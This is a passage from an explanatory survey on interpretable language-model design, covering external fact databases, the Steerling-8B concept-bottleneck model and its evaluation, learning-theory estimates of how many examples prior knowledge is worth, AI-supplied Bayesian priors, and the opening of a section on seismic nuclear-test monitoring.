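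Zhao and colleagues built a database of 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. Reliable sources supported 31.9% of the claims in biographies written by their largest model, which has 382 million parameters. The figure was 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The team's models did about as well as the ordinary ones at general language understanding.

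They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned those facts, and its other abilities did not get worse. A leading method that removes facts by changing the weights somewhat damaged those abilities.

Many systems retrieve documents and add them to a model's input, but the model's weights still contain whatever facts it memorised. Deleting a document may therefore not change the system's answers. Ordinary retrieval can still be more accurate. In one comparison, it completed 75.8% of factual statements correctly, against 58.7% for the model with the fact database, probably because a full article covers more than a list of facts.

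### When facts don't fit the format

A birthplace fits the format of subject, relation and object, but the reason for a retreat fits it badly, as does a claim that holds only under certain conditions. The textual queries are also brittle because the model has to write a relation that resembles the one in the database.

The July 2026 version, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removed both restrictions. Any stretch of text can now be a fact. The model produces a special marker, and its activations at that point serve as the query, replacing the query it used to write in words. During training, each fact comes with a question, and the model learns to give the fact's position and its question similar activations. The stored answers remain ordinary text that people can read and edit, and each one points to its source document.

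From the same Wikipedia text, the new version collected about 240 million facts, compared with 145 million for a rebuilt version of the older system. These are the results for models with 360 million parameters, as percentages:

| | Trivia | Less famous subjects | Hard short questions | Completing statements | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
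| Subject-relation-object database | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Free-text database | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Free-text database switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Free text roughly doubled the scores on trivia and nearly quadrupled them on the hard questions. A version trained on more web text scored 21.7% on the hard questions, and Feldman and colleagues compare this score with those of GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison favors the small model because that model can consult a database, while the benchmark is meant to measure what a model's weights contain.

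The bottom row is the most informative about separation. Feldman and colleagues cite the large drop when they switch the database off as evidence that the facts are no longer in the weights. The more relevant comparison is with the ordinary model, which could memorise the facts during training. On less famous subjects, the model without its database still scores 13.5, against 16.2 for the ordinary one. Either the masking left many facts in the weights, or both models mostly guess, which is quite possible at this size. The difference is clearer for completing statements (27.4 against 46.3) and for trivia in the models trained on web text (9.2 against 18.6). Some of that gap could also arise because the model was never trained to work without its database.

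The free-text version has its own drawbacks. The larger database has 2.2 billion entries, indexed by keys taken from the model's own activations. Further training changes those activations, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the index. Most errors on less famous subjects came from retrieving the wrong fact. The model also fails to look things up when it should, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

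### Has the knowledge left, or only the listed facts?

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a much more ambitious store. His "quasilinguistic neural representations" are graphs in which learned vectors, called embeddings, replace words, and links between the embeddings replace grammar. An embedding can capture the look of a face or the behaviour of a protein better than a sentence can. Many AI systems could read, correct and add to the same store, while their own weights held common sense and frequently used skills.

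Drexler's store could hold knowledge that neither tuples nor short pieces of text can express, but it would be harder to check. He expects the graphs to have parts with distinct meanings, but concedes that in the worst plausible case people could recognise only the topic of an entry, not the information it contains about that topic. Data alone does not determine what a learned variable means, even when the variable is part of a graph. The proposal is an argument about likely designs, and no experiment supports it.

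Existing systems separate much less. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that everyone has a mother and a place of birth, because it is useful in many contexts. Only specific facts that the annotating model recognises go into the database. The weights therefore still hold a mixture of grammar, common sense, unlisted facts and whatever reasoning the model can do. Tests of language understanding show that removing the listed facts did little harm to this mixture, but they can't show that it is free of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues say that the field lacks good benchmarks for telling knowledge and reasoning apart.

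A better test would be to change a fact and ask the model about its consequences. If someone changes Napoleon's birthplace to Genoa in the database, a system that keeps its facts outside its reasoning should also stop saying that he was born on an island. A model that answers "Genoa" but still says he was born on an island has only learned to copy the database entry. Even if a model passed this test, its reasoning would still be unreadable, because the database names the facts the model looks up but not the variables it computes with. Models such as Steerling-8B try to name those variables too.

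## Can a language model be made to compute through named concepts?

Steerling-8B builds on an older design called the concept bottleneck model. In the version that Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020, the network first maps its input x to a list of concepts c, and then predicts the answer y from that list alone:

x → c → y.

A driving network of this kind would turn the camera image into numbers for concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian ahead", then use those numbers to decide whether to brake. Training uses a concept loss, which compares the predicted concepts with labels, and a prediction loss, which compares the predicted answer with the right one. If the step from concepts to decision is linear, the score for "brake" is a weighted sum of the concepts, so anyone can see how much each one contributed.

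The model can use only the concepts on its list, which is a weakness. If the list has no entry for a police officer waving cars through a red light, the officer cannot affect the answer, even when the camera shows her clearly. A complete list is even harder to write for language, because the next word can depend on spelling, on a name mentioned two pages earlier or on the exact digits of a number. Designers therefore add a side channel, a second set of variables u without labels, and predict from both: x → (c, u) → y. This recovers the lost information, but the network can then rely mostly on u and make little use of the named concepts.

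### A label that leaves something out

A unit labelled with one concept can also encode other information, a problem called concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

Suppose the sport unit's activation is 0.95 for texts about women's football and 0.85 for texts about men's football. Both values mean that sport is present, so the concept loss is low. But the next step can use the difference to favour "she" or "he", and training reinforces this because it lowers the prediction loss. Switching the unit off changes the output exactly as calculated from the weights, but the unit's label is still incomplete because it omits gender. An auditor searching for a gender variable would not find one.

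Koh and colleagues addressed this problem by training the first step separately, so that the prediction loss never shapes the concepts. Separate training is difficult in a language model because the model has to learn to work with its own imperfect concept predictions.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, which released the weights in February 2026. It is a diffusion model that learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. It is much larger than earlier concept bottleneck models and has far more concepts.

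Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they built one with a pipeline called Atlas:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model describe each passage with free-form tags. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would go together. The language model scored each cluster for coherence, which eliminated about 17,000, and named the others. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, mostly topics, with about 80 for tone.
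3. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text and ran it on 11 billion passages, more than a trillion tokens in all.

The resulting labels are noisy. A language model rated how well the assigned concepts fitted new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". This rating may be unreliable because the same model wrote the tags and named the clusters, though human raters gave slightly higher scores in earlier stages of the pipeline.

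### How the layer splits a prediction

Like other language models, Steerling-8B has a stack of ordinary layers that produces a list of activations h at each position. The final step multiplies h by a vector W_y for each possible token y, which gives that token's score. Steerling inserts a concept layer just before this step and writes h as a sum:

h = k₁K₁ + … + k_nK_n + u₁U₁ + … + u_mU_m + ε.

Each Kᵢ is a learned direction for a named concept, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is that concept's activation. The Uⱼ are directions for 101,196 further variables that the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed variables are active at any position. Since the final step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

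score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Suppose the model is completing "He was shown a red", and "card" and "light" are the only candidates. These numbers are invented:

| Contribution | "card" | "light" |
|---|---|---|
| "Football refereeing" (named) | 3.60 | −0.45 |
| "Road traffic" (named) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Unnamed variables | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Residual | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total score | 5.40 | 2.45 |

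The first entry could come from multiplying an activation of 0.9 by a dot product of 4. The probability of "card" is e^5.40 / (e^5.40 + e^2.45), or about 95%. If we set the refereeing concept to zero, the scores become 1.80 and 2.90, and the probability of "card" falls to 25%. We can calculate this without running the model again.

However, the equation is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder. The sum always equals h, so the layer passes on what it received. The equation would be just as exact if we split h along 33,732 random directions. If we removed the refereeing concept and then recomputed ε, it would make up the difference and the prediction would stay the same. Whether the named terms mean anything therefore depends on how training shaped them.

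Several parts of the training push the model to use the concepts:

- A concept loss rewards activating a concept somewhere in a passage that has its label. The labels don't specify which word expresses the concept, so the loss uses the probability that it appears at least once, 1 − (1 − k at the first position)(1 − k at the second)….
- A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed variables to cover what the named ones miss, which shrinks the residual.
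- A penalty discourages the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information.
- Training randomly drops part of the residual, so the model can't rely on it fully.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues also fed the correct labels into the sum in place of the model's own concept activations, always at first and then less often. They phased this out by the end of mid-training, a second, shorter stage of training. After that, the prediction loss could again push extra information into the named concepts, and none of their four main measures tests for this.

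*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the original plan, a layer with no residual, in which every prediction had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested a smaller model with and without the residual. They kept the residual because accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 36% with it and 31% without it.

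### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues propose five conditions a model must meet to count as inherently interpretable. The conditions apply to a particular kind of explanation, such as splitting a score into concepts, not to the whole network.

| Condition | What it requires | Does it hold by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | Yes |
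| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it | Yes, for the immediate effect of an edit in the layer |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the edited state | Yes for hiding input words; concept edits need testing |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what its variable encodes | No |
| Coverage | The variables account for a large enough share of the prediction | No |

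The third condition was hard to meet. To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues added that concept's direction to the activations in several layers. They tried this with 72 random concepts, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than asking for them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much lower in quality (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts, generally rarer ones, never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute these problems to the lack of such edits in the model's training.

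The combined score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 when steering exercises were added to mid-training. Prompting had already reached 1.16 before mid-training. A built-in direction for each concept is convenient, but so far it hasn't given better overall control than prompting.

### Does interpretability cost performance?

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer to measure how much it reduces performance. They tested both diffusion models and autoregressive models, which predict text one token at a time. They conclude that the layer shifts the scaling trends by a small, fixed offset, so the reduction does not grow with scale.

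Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets listed for the matched models cover a much narrower range. Among the models without the layer, the largest budget is 17 times the smallest, and among those with it, 31 times. Steerling-8B used about 7,600 times the smallest budget, but it has no matched model without the layer. Guide Labs did not release the training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to train such a model.

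Within the range tested, the gap in loss between models with and without the concept layer seems to shrink as compute increases. Ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 13% in autoregressive models without the layer and 15% in those with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. One likely reason is that every model had the same number of concepts, so the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited compute, models with the layer would be better than those without it. This is hard to believe, and the curves are probably a poor guide to large models. It is reasonable to conclude that the gap didn't grow in small models, but nobody has measured it at 8 billion parameters.

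The falling overhead also depends on keeping the number of named concepts fixed, but Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for detecting it and one for its direction. In the present design, a million named concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. The claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers is based on these two averages. The peer average includes two older models that Steerling beat, while the best peer, OLMo 2, scored 67.3%. The gap was wider after all the models had been trained to follow instructions, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five peers averaging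 45.4%.

We can't attribute these gaps to the concept layer, because Steerling had less compute, and Madsen and colleagues report that they hid too many words late in training and included too little mathematics and code. The results show that a model with this layer can be reasonably capable, but they don't show that the layer barely reduces capability.

The concept labels are also an enormous amount of prior knowledge, but the study doesn't test whether they let the model learn from less text.

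### How much of the prediction has a name?

Guide Labs defined the four measures of interpretability that it reports. All four improved with compute in the small models. This is encouraging because a larger network might have had more ways to bypass the concepts, but each measure has limits.

*Concept contribution* is the share of the score that comes from the concept layer rather than the residual. It was 0.876 after mid-training, so the residual accounted for about 12%. However, this measure combines the named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through the named ones. It also adds absolute values, so contributions that cancel out still count. If the named concepts contributed 10, the unnamed ones −10 and the residual 2, the measure would be 20/22, or 91%, although the final score would equal the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*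 (2026), has better evidence on the residual, reporting that its removal from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

*Concept loss* was 0.002, but a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about the same, because passages have few labels (about eight of 33,732 in a test of the labelling model). The release announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2%, which means that the model ranks a case where a concept is present above one where it is absent about 96% of the time.

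*Independence loss* measures the overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and lower is better. Steerling's loss was 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but much worse than the 0.62 predicted from model size and amount of text. The formula behind the second prediction had fitted the small models better. Steerling's loss then rose to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions.

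*Known concept alignment* measures whether the tokens that a concept most promotes match its name. A language model rated Steerling 3.77 out of 5 on average, where 3 means that many of the tokens are off-topic and 4 means that most fit.

Madsen and colleagues also had people check the names. They took 100 concepts and listed the words that were unusually common in passages with each label. Nine people tried to name the concepts from these lists, with typically three people per concept. They found a clearly recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated several possible names without knowing where they came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The language model is therefore good at naming word lists. But the study tested the labels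 on the training text, not inside the model, so a unit in Steerling might still track something slightly different from its label.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how to label the unnamed variables after training, using the tokens they encourage. Examples include variables for British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. The unnamed variables were typically less coherent than the named ones, scoring about 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure computed from the model's representations. As with sparse autoencoders, nothing guarantees that a second training run would find the same unnamed variables.

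### What happens before the concept layer

Steerling's concept layer comes after 32 ordinary transformer layers. The equation shows that "football refereeing" favoured "card", but not how those layers identified the sentence's topic as football. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

This matters most for reasoning. Suppose the model correctly completes "17 × 24 =" with 408. A concept called "multiplication" has a fixed direction, so it favours the same tokens in the same proportions whichever numbers are being multiplied. It can make numbers more likely, but it can't select 408 here and 391 for 17 × 23. The unnamed variables or the residual must select the answer, unless information about it has leaked into the activations of several named concepts.

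The earlier layers might also settle on "card" first and then activate "football refereeing" because the two go together. A sceptical forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. Changing a concept at the last step does change the scores, so the objection fails there, but it still applies to the earlier layers. To answer it, researchers would have to intervene in those layers and check whether the concepts change as their names suggest.

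### Other ways to build in meaning

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that make different compromises. It counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if the model computes its output through meaningful parts, so that changing those parts changes the output.

CB-LLM also combines named concepts with an unlabelled side channel, but it uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that channel. This addresses the same problem as Steerling's independence penalty. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which captures more shades of meaning but also leaves more room for information that the label omits.

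Codebook models don't use labels. They replace the activations with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, and people have to work out afterwards what each vector means. Backpack models give every word several fixed vectors for its different senses and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them. An engineer can edit one sense and know that the change applies wherever the model uses that sense. However, a sum of fixed senses may not capture meanings that depend on how words interact, and the weights in the sum still come from a network that is hard to interpret.

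CoCoMix trains a model to predict features from a sparse autoencoder and mixes them into the activations partway through the network. Later layers can compute with these concepts, which makes their placement more useful for following the model's reasoning. The concepts are only as good as the autoencoder that supplied them. Other designs use very many small experts or keep most weights at zero, which makes the parts simpler but doesn't name them.

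Researchers have tested most of these designs only on small or medium-sized models. Gao and colleagues warn that the usual measures, such as sparsity, don't reliably show whether people can understand the result. Moving a layer like Steerling's deeper into the network would require a different kind of list of concepts, because most of Atlas's names come from what documents are about. Multiplying numbers involves variables such as "the digit to carry", which few documents mention.

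## How much data is a piece of knowledge worth?

Learning theory offers a way to estimate the value of prior knowledge, such as the concept labels behind Steerling-8B, in training examples. It gives a number of examples that is enough for a learner with that knowledge, and a larger number for a learner without it. The value of the knowledge is roughly the difference between the two numbers.

### Counting the rules that remain

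Suppose ten switches control one lamp through hidden wiring. A learner sees random switch settings, each with the state of the lamp, and must predict whether the lamp is on for new settings. It is learning a yes-no function of ten binary attributes. Let |H| be the number of rules in its hypothesis class H.

The learner picks any rule in H that fits all m of its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong on at most a share ε of new cases, provided that

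m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

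Ten switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and a rule can assign "on" or "off" to each setting, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (709.8 + 3.0)/0.05, or 14,256 examples. Suppose an electrician tells the learner that only three switches matter, without naming them. There are 120 ways to choose three switches and 2⁸ = 256 rules for each choice, which leaves at most 30,720 rules. If the electrician names the three switches, 256 rules are left.

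| What the learner knows | Rules left, at most | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,256 |
| At most four switches matter | 13.8 million | 389 |
| At most three switches matter | 30,720 | 267 |
| Only switches 1, 2 and 3 matter | 256 | 171 |

Most of the saving comes from the vaguer statement that only a few switches matter. Without it, an example reveals nothing about any other setting, because half the rules that fit the data give "on" for an unseen setting and half give "off". If only switches 1, 2 and 3 matter, each example determines the answer for 128 settings.

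These numbers are enough even for the worst wiring and the worst mix of settings, so fewer examples may be enough in other cases. If all settings are equally likely, a learner without any knowledge needs at most about 3,300 examples, because by then it has very probably seen 95% of the settings. With the three switches named, 38 examples are enough to see all eight of their combinations with the same confidence.

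A learner without the knowledge might need far fewer examples than the number guaranteed to be enough, so comparing two such guarantees doesn't prove that knowledge reduces the number needed. MIT's course notes *Learnability and VC Dimension* settle this with a lower bound. In the worst case, a learner needs at least C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Here d is 1,024 without knowledge and 8 with the switches named, so the minimum number of examples also falls steeply.

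The bound also assumes that H contains a perfect rule. A standard version without this assumption requires 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples, and guarantees only a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. Even with the three switches named, this version requires 7,388 examples.

### Knowing what matters without knowing the answer

The electrician never said when the lamp is on, only which switches fix the answer. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, call this kind of statement a *determination*. F determines G if any two cases that agree on F also agree on G:

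F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y), for all x and y.

One of their examples is that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value. Someone who knows this and learns that one car is worth $3,500 can conclude that another car matching it on all six attributes is worth $3,500 too. If the first car is red, they can't conclude that the second is also red, because those attributes don't determine colour. Knowing which attributes determine value doesn't give the price itself, so they still need to know what the first car is worth.

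People often know what determines an answer before they can state a rule for it. For example, nationality largely determines native language, so we can learn a lot about how people in a country speak by listening to one of them, even though no theory predicts the country's vocabulary and grammar from other facts about it. Because such claims have exceptions, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity.

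Russell and Grosof (1990) showed in *Declarative Bias* that committing to a hypothesis class is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence. Restricting a learner is therefore a claim about the world. A system could derive that claim from other things it knows, and the claim could be false. The same is true of equivariance, which restricts a network to rules that respect a symmetry.

Determinations can save examples even if every attribute matters. Russell (1988), in *Tree-Structured Bias*, arranged them in a tree, where a few attributes determine an intermediate property that then helps to determine the answer. Suppose the ten switches feed a tree of nine junctions, each with two inputs and one output, and the learner knows the layout but not what each junction does. Each junction can follow any of 16 rules, so there are at most 16⁹ = 2³⁶ rules for the whole tree, and 559 examples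 are enough. The logarithm of the number of possible rules now grows in proportion to the number of switches instead of doubling with each new one.

The bound counts examples and does not include the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. It also assumes that the examples are drawn at random. Tadepalli and Russell (1998), in *Learning from Examples and Membership Queries with Structured Determinations*, studied learners that can also ask for the answer to an input of their choice. If such a learner is told which three switches matter, it could learn the whole rule by asking about eight inputs, one for each setting of those switches.

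### When the electrician is wrong

Suppose switch 4 also flips the lamp, whatever the other switches do, like the second switch on a staircase. The learner believes that only switches 1, 2 and 3 matter. If all settings are equally likely, the lamp is on half the time for each combination of those three switches, so every rule the learner considers is wrong on 50% of new cases. More examples would not change that, though they would eventually lead the learner without any knowledge to the right rule.

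This learner could at least detect its mistake. Among any 20 examples, at least 12 repeat an earlier combination of the three switches, and each repeat matches the earlier result only half the time. The chance that any rule in the class fits all 20 is therefore at most 1 in 4,096. But real data is noisy, and a learner that allows for noise might attribute the contradictions to it.

A more cautious electrician would have said that at most four switches matter. This is true here, and it raises the sufficient number of examples only from 267 to 389.

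### Preferring rules instead of forbidding them

A learner can also avoid the trap by ruling nothing out. It gives every rule h a prior probability P(h), and among the rules that fit the data it picks the most probable. The bound becomes

m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a bound of this type reduces to the counting version when all rules are equally probable.

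Suppose the learner half believes the electrician. It divides half the probability equally among the 256 rules for switches 1, 2 and 3, and the other half equally among all 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. If the electrician is right, 185 examples are enough, compared with 171 for full trust. If the electrician is wrong, 14,270 are enough, compared with 14,256 for no trust at all. The 14 extra examples are worthwhile because a learner that fully trusts a wrong electrician can stay at chance however many examples it sees.

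*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends this approach under the name "soft inductive biases", meaning a flexible hypothesis class with a preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. A hard restriction is the extreme case, in which some rules have a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the beliefs that result from wrongly ruling out a possibility "absurdly stubborn".

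Ordinary networks already have biases of this kind. *Solomonoff induction* discusses work by Mingard and colleagues on small networks that learn yes-no functions like the lamp's. With random weights, such a network tends to compute a simple function. A real network therefore doesn't start from the top row of the table, and building in the knowledge that few switches matter probably saves much less data than the table suggests.

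### A prior as imaginary patients

Prior knowledge can also concern a quantity, such as the share of patients who get relief from a given dose of a drug. Suppose doctors expect 60%, and trust this about as much as they would a trial of 20 patients. A standard Bayesian analysis (with a beta prior) adds 20 imaginary patients to the data, 12 of whom got relief. If s of n real patients get relief, the estimate is (12 + s)/(20 + n).

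If the true share is 30%, the doctors are badly wrong, but more data gradually reduces the influence of their prior. With typical results, the estimate is 45% after 20 real patients, 35% after 100 and 30.6% after 1,000.

We can work out what the prior is worth. With k imaginary patients, a true share p and a prior guess that is off by b, the expected squared error of the estimate is

(n·p(1 − p) + k²b²) / (n + k)².

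Without a prior, N real patients give an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal shows how many patients would have been equally informative. For 20 real and 20 imaginary patients and a true share of 30%, the results are:

| Prior guess | Equivalent number of real patients | Worth of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 | +60 |
| 40% | 41 | +21 |
| 48% | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 8 | −12 |

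The same 20 imaginary patients can help as much as adding 60 real ones or hurt as much as losing 12, depending on how accurate the guess behind them is. A guess that is off by 10 points is worth about 20 real patients, because a real trial of that size would typically be off by about as much. An exactly correct guess is worth more because it has none of the random error of a real trial.

### How many examples is a prompt worth?

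A learner can also receive knowledge in ordinary language. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the value of such knowledge in labelled examples. They further trained a pretrained language model with 355 million parameters on classification tasks in two ways. The first added a new output layer, called a head, that treated the possible answers as arbitrary categories. The second put each input into a written prompt with a gap, such as a passage followed by a question about it, and read the answer from the word the model put in the gap.

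In 1,892 runs, they trained both versions on increasing numbers of examples and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. The average horizontal distance between the two curves is the number of extra examples the head needed to reach the same accuracy as the prompt. As a control, they replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so that the model had to learn from the examples what each answer meant.

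| Task | Advantage of the prompt over the head (examples) | Advantage with random names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 282 | −122 |
| CB (the same, with very little data) | 90 | 12 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | −424 | −70 |

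The largest saving, 3,506 examples on MNLI, is under 1% of that dataset's 392,702 training examples, while the 90 examples saved on CB are over a third of its 250. Le Scao and Rush used the best prompt for each task, and finding that prompt takes some labelled data.

In the control, where the answers were meaningless names, the prompt kept nearly all of its advantage on MNLI. Changing a prompt's wording also rarely changed the results by more than the random variation between runs. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a format that let the model use what it had learned in pretraining, rather than from the description of the task. On RTE and CB, though, most of the advantage came from the meaningful answer words.

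These figures are out of date, because current models can do such tasks from an instruction alone. *PlotPick* (2026), a tool that uses AI models to read numbers off scientific charts, provides a narrower recent result. A longer, more detailed prompt gave no measurable gain over a two-sentence prompt. The difference was −0.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both compatible with zero. The test used only one run per prompt, and it doesn't imply that the short prompt was worthless, only that further instructions added nothing on this task.

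### Asking an AI model for the prior

A language model can also supply the prior in place of the doctors. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025), Arai and colleagues used Llama 3.3 and MedGemma to produce priors for the rates of adverse events in a clinical trial with several sites. These priors gave better predictions than traditional ones based on earlier trials, and they cut the training data needed by 20%, from 328 patients to 262.

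This does measure how much data knowledge can replace, though it's less clear which knowledge was responsible. Prompts that described the disease did not consistently do better than prompts that left it out. Arai and colleagues conclude that the models' general clinical expertise is enough. But the result would look much the same if the models had proposed a sensible range of rates without knowing anything useful about this disease.

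A model's prior can also assign high probability to wrong values. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (Choi and O'Hagan, May 2026) corrects the prior against real data before using it. An AI model first predicts outcomes for unlabelled cases, and these predictions act as the imaginary observations. A number γ sets their total weight relative to the n real observations, so γ = 1 gives the two sets equal weight.

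This weight grows with the data, which is dangerous when the prior is wrong. A prior worth twenty imaginary patients loses influence as real patients are added, but at a fixed γ, a share γ/(1 + γ) of the prior's error (half of it when γ = 1) remains in the estimate however large n becomes.

For a single numerical outcome, the correction matches percentiles. Suppose a quarter of the AI's predictions are below 6, while a quarter of the real measurements are below 5. The method then replaces a prediction of 6 with 5, and does the same for all other percentiles. The predictions keep their order, but their distribution now matches that of the real measurements.

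Choi and O'Hagan tested this by estimating the 25th percentile of gene activity in yeast, with γ = 1 and between 250 and 1,000 real measurements. With the uncorrected prior, intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time almost never did, and the correction fixed this. In a study of age and income, the uncorrected prior got worse as the real data grew, as one would expect if the intervals narrow around a wrong value. The corrected prior was reliable, but its intervals were only about as good as those from an analysis that ignored the AI.

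The gain was clearer in diagnosing skin diseases, using 58 labelled patients and GPT 5.5's guesses for 235 others. The corrected prior raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points over using the labelled patients alone, and it helped at every strength tested, from γ = 0.01 to 64. The uncorrected prior added at most 1.5 points, and only within a narrow range of strengths. The correction itself requires labelled cases (here, the same 58), so the method still needs real data.

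### Why there is no single rate

Even when a piece of knowledge is perfectly correct, the number of examples it replaces depends on the desired accuracy. In the counting bound, a fact that halves the number of possible rules reduces the examples needed by (ln 2)/ε, where ε is the allowed error. That is about 14 examples at 5% error and 69 at 1%.

How much data a piece of knowledge saves also depends on what the learner already knows. The statement "only switches 1, 2 and 3 matter" saves 14,085 examples for a learner that knows nothing about the wiring, and 96 for one that already knows that only three switches matter, but not which three.

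Sometimes no number of the available examples can replace a piece of knowledge. In the experiments of *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks*, all the measurements came from one small region, and experts' rough statements still helped when the number of measurements changed. More measurements from that region provide little information about the rest of the domain, so we can't express the statements' value as a number of measurements.

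Examples also differ in how long they take to check. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, point out that AI's best-known successes came from tasks where a computer can check an answer in under a second. A million checks that take an hour each would take 114 years if done one at a time. They argue that human knowledge will matter more as AI moves into slower fields such as chemistry. Their test covers one task, writing fast code for graphics processors, where a check takes 2 to 30 minutes. A search that followed stages suggested by human experts beat the existing methods.

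Their formula for such a search shows how much the speed of checking matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^M. One machine can make 168 one-hour checks in a week. With p = 0.001, the search succeeds 15% of the time, and a hint that raises p to 0.01 increases this to 82%. If a check takes one second, the same week allows 604,800 attempts, and the search is almost certain to succeed with or without the hint.

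## What do built-in equations and symmetries save in practice?

Applying the counting bound requires knowing how many rules a piece of knowledge eliminates. Nobody can count them for a network of seismic stations or a molecule, so engineers have to build systems in different ways and compare the results.

Russell gives the example of searching for secret nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna monitors such signals with a worldwide network of sensors. Each station records detections, many of which are noise. A computer has to work out which detections came from the same event, and where and when it happened. In 2009, Russell and colleagues began a project that produced NET-VISA, a system for this task. It uses a probabilistic model of how events produce detections to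 search for the set of events that best explains what the stations recorded.

### Which parts of NET-VISA are physics?

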